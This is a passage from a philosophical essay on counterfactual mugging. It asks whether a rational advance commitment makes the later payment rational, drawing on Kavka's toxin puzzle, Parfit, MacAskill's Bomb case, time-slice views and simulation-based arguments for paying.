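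Demski accepts something close to this. He says his argument favours paying except in a finite number of muggings that the agent already knows about when she considers the question. Leong answers that paying is hardest to justify in the mugging the agent currently faces, and that future muggings were never the difficulty.

Demski then questions whether an agent could ever be in the position Leong describes. Evolution or a designer has shaped agents, or they have learned from similar problems, and he sees no principled line between this preparation and thinking ahead. If an agent did face a single problem in true isolation, he says, any behaviour would be reasonable because the agent would have had no chance to learn. This does not show that the agent must pay. He also warns that much of his argument fails for agents with limited reasoning, although he still thinks it right to pay.

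### Winning, before and after the toss

Yudkowsky defended taking one box in Newcomb's problem with the slogan that rational agents should win. People who take two boxes leave with less money, and he saw no point in staying loyal to a way of reasoning that makes people poorer. Demski likewise says that the purpose of a way of thinking about decisions is to win. But Leong points out that the later self in the mugging can win by keeping her $100, and that the people who urge her to pay are the ones asking for loyalty to a way of reasoning.

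Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each play once, and half of each group sees heads. The payers gain $4,950,000 in total and the refusers gain nothing, so the payers do better as a group. Among the 500 people in each group who saw tails, however, the refusers do better, because each payer has lost $100 and the refusers have lost nothing. The choice of comparison matters much less in Parfit's hitchhiker, because hardly any refusers reach the city to be counted.

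Payers do better in repeated games. Over ten separate muggings at the original stakes, a payer finishes ahead unless the coin falls tails all ten times, which happens to about one payer in a thousand. Someone who judges winning over a lifetime of such games will find it obvious that payers win, although Nesov's agent plays only once.

A good decision can have a bad result. Verbeek gives the example of someone who turns down a certain $1 for a 10% chance of $100. If she ends up with nothing, she was unlucky, but it would be a fallacy to infer that she chose badly. Similarly, Ruth's loss on tails does not show that she was wrong to adopt the policy of paying. But if we judge decisions by how much success the agent can expect, we still have to decide which expectations to use, as Verbeek points out. Ruth expected to gain $4,950 when she made her resolution and expects to lose $100 when she acts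 on it.

Verbeek argues mainly against the view that success is both necessary and sufficient to show that a procedure for choosing is rational. He finds this view in the philosopher David Gauthier, among others, and reports an objection to it from David Velleman. Picking a procedure because it succeeds is already a choice, and a theory of rational choice is supposed to specify how to make choices. The appeal to success therefore assumes part of what it is meant to establish. Verbeek still gives success some role in judging procedures, but thinks success alone cannot decide between them.

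Velleman's objection fits the mugging well. Anyone who chooses whether to measure winning before or after the toss has already decided whether the later self should answer to her earlier expectations, so people who disagree about that can't use the slogan to persuade each other.

Soares argues against granting the refusers even a partial victory. The philosopher Will MacAskill has objected that theories like UDT tell people to give up money they would otherwise be certain to keep. In the version of the hitchhiker case that Soares discusses, for example, a hitchhiker who has reached the city would be $10,000 richer if she didn't pay. Soares replies that this compares paying with something that could not have happened. If the driver predicts accurately, a traveller who would not pay is left to die in the desert, so nobody reaches the city and then refuses to pay. The hitchhiker should therefore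 imagine that if she didn't pay, she would have died. If the driver might be wrong, Soares would have her consider separately the case where the driver reasoned correctly about her, and apply the same reasoning to it.

Critics will find it odd for her to imagine herself in the desert when she can see the cash machine, and Soares accepts that this is debatable. Even if he is right, his reply does not carry over to the mugging. Omega asks for the $100 whether or not the agent would pay, so she can keep the money without contradicting anything she has seen, even if Omega never makes a mistake. She wins by paying only if one counts the $10,000 she would have received on heads, which brings back the disagreement about when to measure.

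### The premise in dispute

People on both sides can accept the first three premises, with the qualifications above, and still disagree about what the later self should do. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a LessWrong post, proposes a compromise based on the general agreement about binding oneself in advance. It proposes that readers make one broad commitment now, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

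If this commitment has really changed someone's character, she pays Omega. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*, she can explain her payment as loyalty to her past self without claiming that it is rational. She may even call the payment irrational and say that she was rational to make herself pay. She would then pay without accepting premise 4.

Carlsmith suspects that little more than the word "rational" is at stake here. The only dispute he still sees about the hitchhiker is whether to call her payment itself rational or an irrational act that follows from a rational disposition. This may be true of two people who have both committed and will both pay, but it is less convincing for someone who has made no commitment and is deciding what to do with her $100. She will hand the money over if she accepts premise 4, and may well keep it if she rejects the premise.

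Premise 4 also sets no limit on how much the agent must give up. Leong imagines a version in which the agent loses her hand on tails and Omega would have saved her life on heads. Many people would agree to these terms before the toss, and would pay to make the agreement binding. Premise 4 implies that, if the coin lands tails, they should give up the hand even when nothing forces them to. Leong thinks the inconsistency between the two selves might persuade someone to part with $100, but perhaps not to submit to torture.

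Demski answers with a case about trust. You know someone who would risk great harm to save your life because he trusts you to do the same for him, and now you can save his life by sacrificing your hand. Most people will feel inclined to do it, but partly because the sacrifice would save a friend who is in danger. In Leong's version of the mugging, the only person the policy could have saved is the agent herself, and she is in no danger.

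Suppose Bea's device breaks just after the coin lands tails, so she is free to refuse when Omega asks for the $100. She still thinks she was right to buy the device. She agrees that she bought it only to make sure she would pay, and that Ruth pays without one, but she refuses anyway. Under CDT and EDT, neither buying the device nor refusing to pay was a mistake. Anyone who accepts premise 4 must say that the refusal was a mistake, and must explain why without appealing to the price of the device, which Bea cannot get back.

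## Why a rational commitment may not make the later act rational

Critics of the bridge premise think Bea does nothing wrong when she refuses. Buying the device and handing over the $100 are separate acts, and the reasons for the first need not be reasons for the second. To show this, critics describe people who have good reason to become disposed to do something but no good reason to do it.

### Intentions worth having

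In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, a billionaire offers an agent a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire can detect intentions. He pays tomorrow morning, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. She may not use contracts, bets or hypnosis to give herself the intention.

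A million dollars is well worth a day's illness, so she would like to intend to drink. But by tomorrow afternoon she will already either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. If she sees this tonight, it is doubtful that she can intend to drink, since people normally intend to do something because they see a reason to do it.

If the rules allowed her to buy a drug that would make her drink the toxin, she should be willing to pay most of the million for it. According to the bridge premise, it would then be rational to drink without the drug too. Suppose the billionaire's detector misfires and he pays someone who never intended to drink. She would have bought the drug if she had had the chance, so the premise implies that it would be rational for her to drink the toxin, though few people would do so.

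Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) had already described a graver case. A nation believes that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will deter its rival from attacking, and that the rival would see through a bluff. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka argues that the nation would be right to intend to retaliate, because the intention will very probably prevent a catastrophe, but that it would be wrong to actually retaliate.

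This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which Kavka finds, at least implicitly, in moral philosophers from Abelard to Sidgwick. He explains that the principle usually works because most intentions matter only by leading to the intended act, so we can judge the intention by the act. A deterrent intention also affects what someone else does, even if nobody carries it out, and this effect can outweigh its other effects. The commitment device in the mugging is valuable for a similar reason, since the earlier self adopts it to change what Omega predicts.

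Kavka's paradox is mainly about morality. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis pairs it with a version about rationality, in which forming an intention serves a person's ends but fulfilling it would not. Lewis agrees with Kavka that the intention can be right and the act wrong. Gauthier disagrees, arguing that someone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Dworkin sides with Gauthier in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), holding that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

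Lewis replies that his two judgements are consistent because one is about forming an intention today and the other is about retaliating tomorrow. He thinks it sad, but not contradictory, that an act one should perform might cause one that one shouldn't. This answers the charge of inconsistency against someone who approves of both Bea's purchase and her refusal. It does not prove that she is right to refuse, since two judgements can be consistent without both being true.

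Lewis also considers an argument on Gauthier's side. A person cannot give herself an intention just by saying "I shall". She has to implant a desire that will move her to act, and acting on that desire then gets her something she wants. So if it was rational to implant the intention, it seems rational to fulfil it. Lewis answers that fulfilling it is rational only in a minimal sense, because the act satisfies one desire that does not fit with the rest of what she wants. In counterfactual mugging, the argument would at most support paying for an agent who has taken a pill that makes her care about honouring bets, and it gives no reason to pay to an agent without that desire.

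Kavka's second paradox is more of a problem for critics of the bridge premise. He argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the deterrent intention, even though she ought to, because she can see conclusive reasons against carrying it out. She could form it only by becoming less rational or less good. A parallel argument applies to Ruth, who resolves to pay on tails. If she knows she has conclusive reason to refuse on tails, she cannot rationally intend to pay, and must buy a device like Bea's to commit herself. The critics therefore have to accept that a fully rational agent may be unable to commit herself just by resolving to pay, as Ruth does.

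### Parfit on rational irrationality

Derek Parfit defended the same separation between dispositions and acts with a case he called Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after an idea of Thomas Schelling's. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. Threats and even torture no longer influence him, so the robber can see that he has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug was rational, but that does not make everything the man does under its influence rational. If he burns his possessions because he treasures them, he is acting irrationally.

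Someone might reply that the man's raving is useful while the robber is watching, so it would be rational even without the drug if he could fake it well enough. Parfit has a case that avoids this difficulty, and he developed his argument in "Bombs and Coconuts", his reply to Gauthier. Two people live on an island, and one has a bomb and always carries out his threats. The other escapes serving him by becoming someone who ignores threats and making this obvious. One day the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The other ignores the threat, and both die.

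Becoming someone who ignores threats was a good idea, since it freed him. But it looks plainly irrational for him to refuse to hand over a coconut when he knows that refusing will kill him. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act irrationally, but that the act itself is still irrational. Gauthier holds that if the disposition was rational, the refusal was rational too.

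All these cases count against the bridge premise, but most differ from the mugging because the harmful act is required only when something has gone wrong. A nation retaliates only if deterrence has failed, and the islander dies only because his disposition did not have its usual effect. In the mugging, a payer expects to lose $100 half the time, so having to pay doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong. This makes it easier to regard the payment as the cost of a good arrangement. In the toxin puzzle, too, drinking would be part of the arrangement even if everything went as planned, but it still seems pointless.

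### Guaranteed Payoffs and the bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) argues against functional decision theory (FDT), a relative of UDT. An FDT agent considers what would follow if her decision procedure gave a different output, including in any simulation of it that a predictor has run. MacAskill offers a general principle against paying, called Guaranteed Payoffs. When an agent knows what state the world is in and how much utility each of her acts would bring, she should choose the act that brings the most.

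The later self in the mugging is in this position, so the principle implies that she should refuse. It also implies that Parfit's hitchhiker should keep her money once she is safe in town, which will make some readers doubt the principle. MacAskill expects another objection, that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world. He answers that one could write a similar principle for people who are almost certain.

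MacAskill describes a case called Bomb to show what happens when a theory violates the principle. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes Left, she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor also left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

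Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100 and live. According to MacAskill, under FDT she should take Left and burn to death, because if her procedure had produced "Left", the simulation would have produced it too, and there would have been no bomb.

A comment under MacAskill's essay points out that he doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty box, her taking Left shows nothing about what she would do if she saw a bomb, and UDT also recommends Right. If she saw a bomb, the agent might wonder whether she is the simulation, in which case taking Left would hurt nobody. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* avoids both complications because, in its version of Bomb, the predictor predicts what the agent would do if she saw a bomb in Left, and need not use a simulation to do so.

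In this version, suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. Compare her two policies before she sees the boxes:

- If she would take Left even on seeing a bomb, her expected loss is D divided by a trillion trillion.
- If she would take Right on seeing a bomb, she almost always sees one, so her expected loss is almost exactly $100.

The first policy is better unless D is more than about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If she values her life at $10 billion, the risk from adopting it costs her about a hundredth of a trillionth of a dollar. So if she could commit herself before the predictor examined her, she should pay almost $100 for a device that makes her take Left. Buying it after the examination would no longer be rational under CDT, for the same reason as with Omega's old scans.

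If she has no device and sees the bomb, the bridge premise implies that it is rational to take Left, since it would have been rational to pay for a device that forced her to. The arithmetic has the same form as the arithmetic for paying Omega, but the conclusion is much harder to accept. In Bomb, she gives up her life for a policy that would have saved her $100, whereas the agent in the mugging gives up $100 for a policy that would have brought her $10,000.

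Paying Omega can also seem sensible for reasons that don't apply in Bomb. Someone who pays can tell herself that she lost an even bet and is settling up, and she will still have the rest of her life to enjoy. If the agent in Bomb really is someone who takes Left, she sees a bomb only because the predictor made an almost impossible mistake about her. Like the attacked nation, she would be carrying out a policy after it had failed to prevent the disaster it was meant to prevent. Taking Left would kill her, and she has no one else to consider, so it is hard to find any other reason for her to do it.

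A supporter of paying could limit the premise to cases where the unforced act brings only a small loss. She could then pay Omega and also take Right in Bomb. But the earlier calculation already included the large loss in Bomb, and still favored the policy because that loss was so unlikely. If a large loss can justify abandoning a policy that was chosen with that loss in mind, she needs to explain why a small loss can't.

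Demski accepts that the agent should take Left. His comments on MacAskill's essay argue that Guaranteed Payoffs assumes what is in dispute, because the two sides disagree about which probabilities to use in judging utility. He holds that CDT and EDT fail in Bomb when judged by the prior. He compares the agent to a gambler who has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and complains that the bet no longer looks rational. He thinks the bet was still a good one, and that a complaint was to be expected if it lost.

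In a further reply, Demski says that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it. He calls this the problem's construction and judges agents by how well they do across all the situations it might lead to. In Bomb, agents who take Left almost never face a bomb, so taking Left does best by this standard.

He is right that the principle cannot settle the argument by itself. Applied to the mugging, it amounts to little more than the claim that the later self should act on what she now knows, which someone who pays denies. But his gambler has already lost and has nothing left to decide. The agent in Bomb can still save her life by paying $100, so she is more like a gambler who can still take back her stake. The bridge premise was supposed to establish whether she should take it back.

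In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reaches a similar standstill over blackmail. Suppose an agent can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows that nobody will blackmail her again. Schwarz thinks she would be insane to refuse, and he considers it irrelevant that people known to refuse are seldom blackmailed. He admits that neither he nor FDT's supporters can prove their verdicts from neutral premises. Bomb adds a reason to doubt that the bridge premise is as obvious as it looks when only $100 is at stake.

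### What a device takes away

Schwarz also gives an argument that does not depend on a reaction to a particular case. Schwarz says that an agent who has bound herself to take one box in Newcomb's problem does not decide to take it when the time comes. Binding has turned her into an automaton that carries out her earlier plan, whatever she now believes or wants. So the value of binding shows that she may do better by having no decision to make, but not how she should decide if she has one.

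Even if it is rational to force your later self to pay, it may not be rational for your later self to pay freely. The earlier self wants to ensure the later payment, whether or not the later self has any reason to make it. Similarly, a person might pay someone to lock her kitchen at night, and the lock would be worth the money even if, on a particular night, she had an excellent reason to eat.

Of these commitment devices, only force removes the later self's decision. The others give her a new reason to pay. Under Nesov's contract, she pays to avoid the penalty, and if she has changed what she cares about, she pays because of her new concern. It is hard to see why someone who is not forced and has no new reason should also pay.

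Schwarz applies this to the design of agents. Making people follow FDT is one way to get them to resist blackmail, but giving them a strong sense of pride would work too. If a victim of blackmail would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit, refusing is rational for him even under CDT. An agent's success may therefore be evidence that she has useful desires rather than the right theory of how to act on them.

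Schwarz himself describes how a supporter of paying might reply. Instead of blindly following a good plan, an agent could deliberately choose whatever agents who do well are disposed to choose. He notes that several non-standard theories, including FDT, grow out of this idea. Omega would reward such an agent on heads just as it rewards an automaton. So someone can decide to pay without a device, and it would be useful to be such a person. But this does not yet give someone who wants only money and knows that the coin fell tails a reason to decide that way.

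### When the later self knows more

The later self remembers everything the earlier self knew, and has also learned how the coin fell. Both want the agent to have as much money as possible. If two friends had the same goal and one knew everything the other knew and more, we would normally let the better-informed friend decide. So why should the earlier self's plan overrule the later self's judgment?

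A supporter of paying can answer, as Demski does, that the earlier self's plan already allowed for tails. An example in MacAskill's essay helps explain this answer. He imagines an agent who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones but, after tasting both, prefers hummus. He argues that if she judges by her prior, she should still choose avocado, which is absurd.

Demski replies that UDT does not recommend this. The best policy under the prior is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like, so she should choose hummus. An updateless agent uses what she has learned to tell which part of her policy applies, but not to change the probabilities by which she judges the policy.

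In most situations, it makes no difference which of these an agent does. Suppose that a coin falls and she acts after seeing it. If what she gets on heads depends only on what she does on heads, and likewise for tails, then the value of her policy is

0.5 × (value on heads of her act on heads) + 0.5 × (value on tails of her act on tails).

She makes the whole sum as large as possible by making each part as large as possible. The earlier self therefore wants the later self to do whatever is best given what she has learned. But in the mugging, what the agent gets on heads depends on what she would do on tails:

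0.5 × (value on heads of her act on tails) + 0.5 × (value on tails of her act on tails).

Paying lowers the earlier self's expected value by $50 through the outcome where she is asked to pay, and raises it by $5,000 through the other outcome. The later self counts only the outcome where she is asked to pay. So although both selves want money, the earlier self would like to stop the later one from acting on her better information.

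The earlier self can buy the device without thinking that her later self would judge badly. The critics may seem to owe an explanation of why she would pay thousands of dollars to overrule someone who is better informed and wants the same thing. She does so because Omega responds to what her later self would do with the information. She might say, "I want you to be unable to refuse, because that improves my chances now. If you were free, you would have no reason to pay." If she can consistently say this, she can buy the device without accepting the bridge premise.

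The sandwich example therefore does not clearly favor either side. It shows that a person can follow an earlier policy without ignoring what she has learned, but not that she should keep giving weight to heads after she learns that the coin landed tails.

### Earlier selves as other people

A more general doubt is whether a past plan has any authority at all. Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), and Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), defend the view that what a person can rationally think or do depends on her state at the time. On this view, her past attitudes can be evidence for her, just as another person's can, but they have no special authority over her.

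If a trustworthy stranger had resolved yesterday that the later self should pay Omega, she might wonder whether he knew something she didn't. If she found that he had known nothing about the coin and had hoped for a share of the $10,000, his resolution would give her no reason to pay. On the time-slice view, her own earlier resolution has no more weight than his. She can remember that she made it for the chance of winning $10,000, and she knows that chance is gone.

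Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* takes a related approach to a case from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. An agent first chooses whether to take only an opaque box or also a transparent one, which is empty. The opaque box contains $100 only if a very reliable predictor expected her to take just that box. Before she sees what is in it, she must bet on whether the predictor was right about her. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that the predictor was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

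| Plan | If the predictor expected one box | If the predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that the predictor was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that the predictor was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that the predictor was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet that the predictor was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Once she has chosen her boxes, she should bet that the predictor was right, since it nearly always is. But each plan that includes this bet pays less than another plan. In both columns, the first plan pays $50 less than the fourth, and the third pays $50 less than the second. Ahmed uses this as an argument against CDT, because an agent who follows CDT can know in advance that some other pair of choices would leave her richer.

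Schwarz answers that the agent never gets to choose a pair. At each point she controls only what she does then, and she should treat her future acts like those of another person. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would each have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, a plan can be better than what the agent does even if she could not have chosen it. Schwarz thinks that evaluating whole plans can distort the agent's situation by assuming control she does not have.

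In counterfactual mugging, the best plan is a policy of paying, but the later self is choosing only whether to hand over $100. She cannot now adopt the policy and collect its benefits on heads. If Schwarz is right, the fact that paying is the best plan does not by itself count against refusing.

Ruth might object that she did have control, because she settled what she would do when she made her resolution the day before the toss. She might add that it is wrong to treat her later self as a stranger whose choice she could only predict. The time-slice view cannot just assume an answer to whether a resolution can give an agent this kind of control without being merely another commitment device. The objection doesn't help Nesov's agent, though, since she made no resolution.

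The time-slice view also leaves open one way of defending the payment. An agent might believe, when she acts, that she ought to follow the policy that is best by a certain prior. She would then be applying a standard she currently accepts rather than obeying an earlier self, much as someone may follow a rule without caring who wrote it. The view defeats appeals to the authority of the past, but it does not settle which standard a person should accept in the present.

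### Whether the quarrel is about a word

This disagreement can seem to have little to do with how anyone should live. Carlsmith suggested that once everyone agrees on which disposition to have, they may be arguing only about whether to call the act "rational" too. The researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*, also sees much of the disagreement as semantic, with the two camps asking different questions about what "right" means.

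MacAskill makes this suggestion more precise by proposing that we use CDT to evaluate acts, characters, rules and everything else separately. He points out that the standard for success need not be the best guide to achieving it. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she plays better by following advice such as not bringing her queen out too early. Evaluated separately, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. MacAskill rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" for such cases because the disposition is rational but the act that results from it is not, so no single thing is both rational and irrational.

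Carlsmith's suggestion seems right, or nearly right, about two people who have both bound themselves to pay Omega. One calls paying rational and the other calls it the irrational result of a rational commitment, but they act alike, and neither label changes what happens.

Suppose someone with no commitment device and no prior resolution asks both of them for advice after the coin has fallen tails. They can both tell her that it would have been good to be a payer before the toss. She accepts this and asks whether to hand over the $100. The first tells her to pay. The second, if she means what she says about the act, tells her to keep the money. They would still disagree if they dropped the word "rational" and talked only about what to do.

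Telling her to acquire the best disposition now doesn't help, because the two advisers disagree about which probabilities she should use to judge which disposition is best. The best disposition is to pay in other muggings but not this one if she uses her present probabilities, and to pay in this one too if she uses those she held before the toss.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* has the same difficulty when it calls the general commitment it proposes tautologically good. This claim is plausible for a reader who has not met Omega. But for an agent who has just seen the coin land tails, the commitment would cost $100 immediately, and she could secure any later benefits with a commitment that begins tomorrow.

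In the post's retelling of Bomb, someone who made the general commitment long ago reaches for the safe box, but something stops his hand a few inches away. He has become so attached to his past commitments that he cannot betray them, so he takes the bomb. If he really can't take the safe box, the argument about what he should do may make no practical difference. Nesov's agent has no such attachment, so she still has to choose whether to hand over the $100 or keep it.

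## Reasons to pay that do not depend on the past self

An agent might pay Omega the $100 without deferring to her earlier self. She defers if she pays because paying was the best policy from a standpoint she has since left or only imagines having occupied. But she could also pay because she doubts that the coin fell tails, because she cares what would have happened on heads, because paying will benefit her later, or because her choice is evidence about what Omega has already done. If one of these reasons explains why people feel she ought to pay, their feeling is not evidence for the bridge premise.

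### The agent might be a simulation

When the coin falls heads, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done on tails. Suppose it does this by running an exact simulation of her, in which a simulated Omega announces that the coin fell tails and asks for $100. The simulated agent has the same memories as the real one and sees the same things, so an agent who hears the request should wonder which one she is.

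The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied this idea to Newcomb's problem in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He says that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. Cooper and colleagues work out that, under CDT, an agent in the simulation causes the predictor to put in the million by taking one box. If she gives equal credence to being real and being simulated, she expects to gain $499,500 more by taking one box than by taking both.

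In the mugging, Omega questions one simulated agent if the coin falls heads and one real agent if it falls tails, so she should think each equally likely. If she is simulated, paying causes the real agent to receive $10,000. If she is real, it costs her $100. Provided that the simulated agent cares about the real one, paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

This is the ex ante value of the paying policy, but now a CDT agent calculates it after hearing that the coin fell tails. She would pay even if she thought the chance that she was simulated was only slightly above 1%.

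An agent who pays because she might be in Omega's simulation is acting on her current probabilities, not deferring to anyone. Omega never lies to the real agent, but it runs the simulation only if the coin falls heads, so when it tells the simulated agent that the coin fell tails, the announcement is false. An agent who might be simulated therefore doesn't know that the coin fell tails. Anyone who insists that she does know this, as the original case supposes, must also say that she knows she is real, but the argument requires her to be unsure of that.

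The calculation also assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to have the $10,000. The simulated agent will never receive it herself, and she may stop existing as soon as she answers. If an agent cares only about what happens to her from now on, she gains nothing by paying if she is simulated and loses $100 if she is real. Paying is worth −$50 to her on average, so she refuses.

One reply is that she remembers the real agent's whole life and thinks of that person as herself, so her self-interest already covers the real agent. Someone who thinks that a person survives only through physical or mental continuity will disagree, and decision theory can't settle the matter. But she will pay even if she cares only slightly about the real agent, as long as a dollar for the real agent is worth more than a cent to her. The problem also disappears if she wants the money for, say, a hospital,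 because both agents want the hospital to have it.

Omega might also predict her choice without simulating her, just as a barista can predict a regular customer's order without creating a copy of the customer. Omega might deduce from a brain scan that she would pay, without anyone experiencing the request. By Aaronson's definition, anything that predicts her as well as she could predict herself is another copy of her. The argument then does not depend on how Omega makes its prediction, but someone who doubts that a deduction can be uncertain about its own identity has no reason to accept the definition.

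### How far the simulation argument extends

Cooper and colleagues ask whether suitable beliefs about who and where the agent is can always make CDT agree with the ex ante best policy. They evaluate policies ex ante in the evidential way, supposing that the agent has a policy and asking what to expect. The best policy can therefore be to pay an Omega who scanned her at birth, even though a CDT agent would never have had a reason to buy a device that made her pay.

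They begin with Generalised Thirding, the rule that an agent's credence that she is in a given position should be proportional to the number of times she expects someone with her evidence to be in it. If Omega questions one agent on each side of the coin, this gives the even split used above. The choice of rule matters more if Omega runs a simulation however the coin falls. On tails, it then questions both a simulated agent, whose answer has no effect, and the real one. Generalised Thirding gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. The rival rule, halfing, keeps the probability of heads at one half and divides the rest between the two agents on tails.

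At the original stakes, she pays under either rule. But if the prize is only $60, the paying policy loses $20 on average. Under halfing, paying seems to be worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.25 × 100, or $5, so she pays. Under Generalised Thirding, paying is worth about −$13, so she refuses, as she would have wanted to before the toss.

The argument does not require a perfect predictor. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor that is right 75% of the time as one that simulates the agent half the time and guesses at random otherwise. If Omega works like this, an agent who hears the request has a one-in-three chance of being simulated, and paying is worth ⅓ × $10,000 − ⅔ × $100, or about $3,267.

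To go beyond such cases, they allow the agent to randomise, and describe a prediction by a function. If she would pay with probability p, the function gives the probability that Omega predicts payment. What they can prove depends on how smooth the function is:

- Some functions can be reproduced exactly by sampling her choice a fixed number of times and acting on the results. She can treat each sample as a simulation, and every ex ante best policy is then compatible with CDT.
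- If the function is continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. For each series of closer and closer approximations, there are CDT policies that approach the best ones for the original problem.
- If the function is differentiable, a broader rule called Generalised Generalised Thirding makes every ex ante best policy compatible with CDT, without supposing that anyone runs a simulation.

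The main results concern an agent who has the same evidence wherever she decides, but an appendix extends them to agents who might observe different things, such as heads or tails.

A policy can be compatible with CDT and still be bad. It is compatible if an agent who expects to follow it sees no act that would serve her better. Cooper and colleagues show that, for differentiable functions, these are exactly the policies for which a small shift towards any act would bring no first-order improvement ex ante. The best policies meet this condition. In one of their examples, a prisoner does best to cooperate with her twin with a probability of about 0.88, but a probability of about 0.36, the worst she could choose, is also compatible with CDT.

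The same thing can happen in the mugging. Suppose that on heads Omega runs two simulations and rewards the agent only if both pay. By Generalised Thirding, she is simulated with probability two thirds. If she expects to pay, she expects the other simulation to pay too, so paying is worth ⅔ × 10,000 − ⅓ × 100, or about $6,633. If she expects to refuse, she expects the other simulation to refuse too, so paying would earn her nothing if she is simulated and cost her $100 if she is not. That is an average loss of about $33, so she refuses. Either policy is stable once she expects to follow it, though the policy of paying is worth $4,950 more. With a single simulation, paying is the only policy that CDT permits.

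The limit is firmer for discontinuous functions, as when Omega rewards those who are certain to pay but gives nothing to someone who would pay 999 times out of 1,000. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one discontinuous problem, though not necessarily in all of them, no acceptable theory of self-locating belief makes the best policy compatible with CDT. An acceptable theory must allow the agent to suspect that she is an exact copy of herself whenever one might exist, and must not let her believe that she is somewhere she could not possibly be.

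It is also hard to say what the beliefs mean when there is no simulation. Under Generalised Generalised Thirding, an agent's credence that she is the prediction depends on weights chosen to match how strongly the prediction responds to her policy, and infinitely many sets of weights work. In another version of the prisoners example, one suitable choice makes the agent one-third confident that she is herself rather than part of her twin, and another makes her one-sixth confident, yet she should cooperate in both cases. People cannot so easily swap their ordinary beliefs about who they are. The theorem shows that CDT can recommend paying given suitable beliefs, but a later self who is sure that she is real may see no reason to adopt them.

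### Caring about what did not happen

An agent who is certain that the coin fell tails might still want things to go well for the person she would have been if it had fallen heads. If she values a dollar for that person at more than a cent of her own, the $10,000 outweighs the $100. She must also think that her choice determines what Omega would have done on heads, which does not count as an effect under CDT.

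Such concern is easiest to understand if the other outcome is real. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin would fall heads in some worlds and tails in others, and paying would be like giving money to a distant relative. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov rules this out by supposing that the coin falls the same way in nearly all worlds. The agent then has to care about someone who doesn't exist. With an ordinary coin, she can at least describe this person as someone with her name and memories who would have been $10,000 richer if Omega's thumb had moved slightly differently and the coin had fallen heads.

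The coin can be replaced with a digit of pi that nobody has calculated. Omega will ask for $100 if the digit is odd, and would have paid $10,000 if it were even, on the usual condition. An agent who can't do the calculation gives odd and even equal probability, so the paying policy still seems to be worth $4,950. Then she learns that the digit is odd. Unlike the coin, the digit could not have turned out differently without contradicting the rules of arithmetic. The person who would have received the $10,000 is therefore not a possible person in the ordinary sense, and it is difficult to say whom the agent would help by paying.

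If Omega always uses the same position in pi, she can't answer that it could have picked one where the digit is even. She would then have to extend her concern to impossible situations or admit that her reason for paying applies only to the coin version. Someone who defers to the earlier standpoint doesn't need to imagine a beneficiary in either version, but she has to explain why she should use probabilities from before she knew the digit.

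The pi version can help people find out why they want to pay. If they would pay after the coin toss but not after learning the digit, they probably want to pay partly because they care about the person on heads. Such concern isn't irrational, but an agent who lacks it doesn't seem to be making a mistake either. Once the coin has fallen tails, she has no more reason to acquire it than to buy a commitment device.

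### Later benefits and adopted goals

Most people have never met a stranger whose conduct towards them could have no further consequences, so their intuitions about Omega probably take the future into account. According to LessWrong's wiki entry, repeated play makes paying beneficial, but that benefit depends on how much paying today changes the agent's prospects in later rounds.

Suppose paying today makes her more likely, by an amount d, to be someone who pays in a later game, and that she expects n more games at the original stakes. Each is worth $4,950 more on average to someone who pays, so she should pay today if

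4,950 × n × d > 100.

With one more game to come, d only needs to be slightly over 2%, but it could be zero. If she can refuse today and still be certain to pay next week, a perfect Omega will foresee that, and refusing today will cost her nothing. Repetition gives her a reason to pay only if what she does today affects what she does later or what Omega believes she will do.

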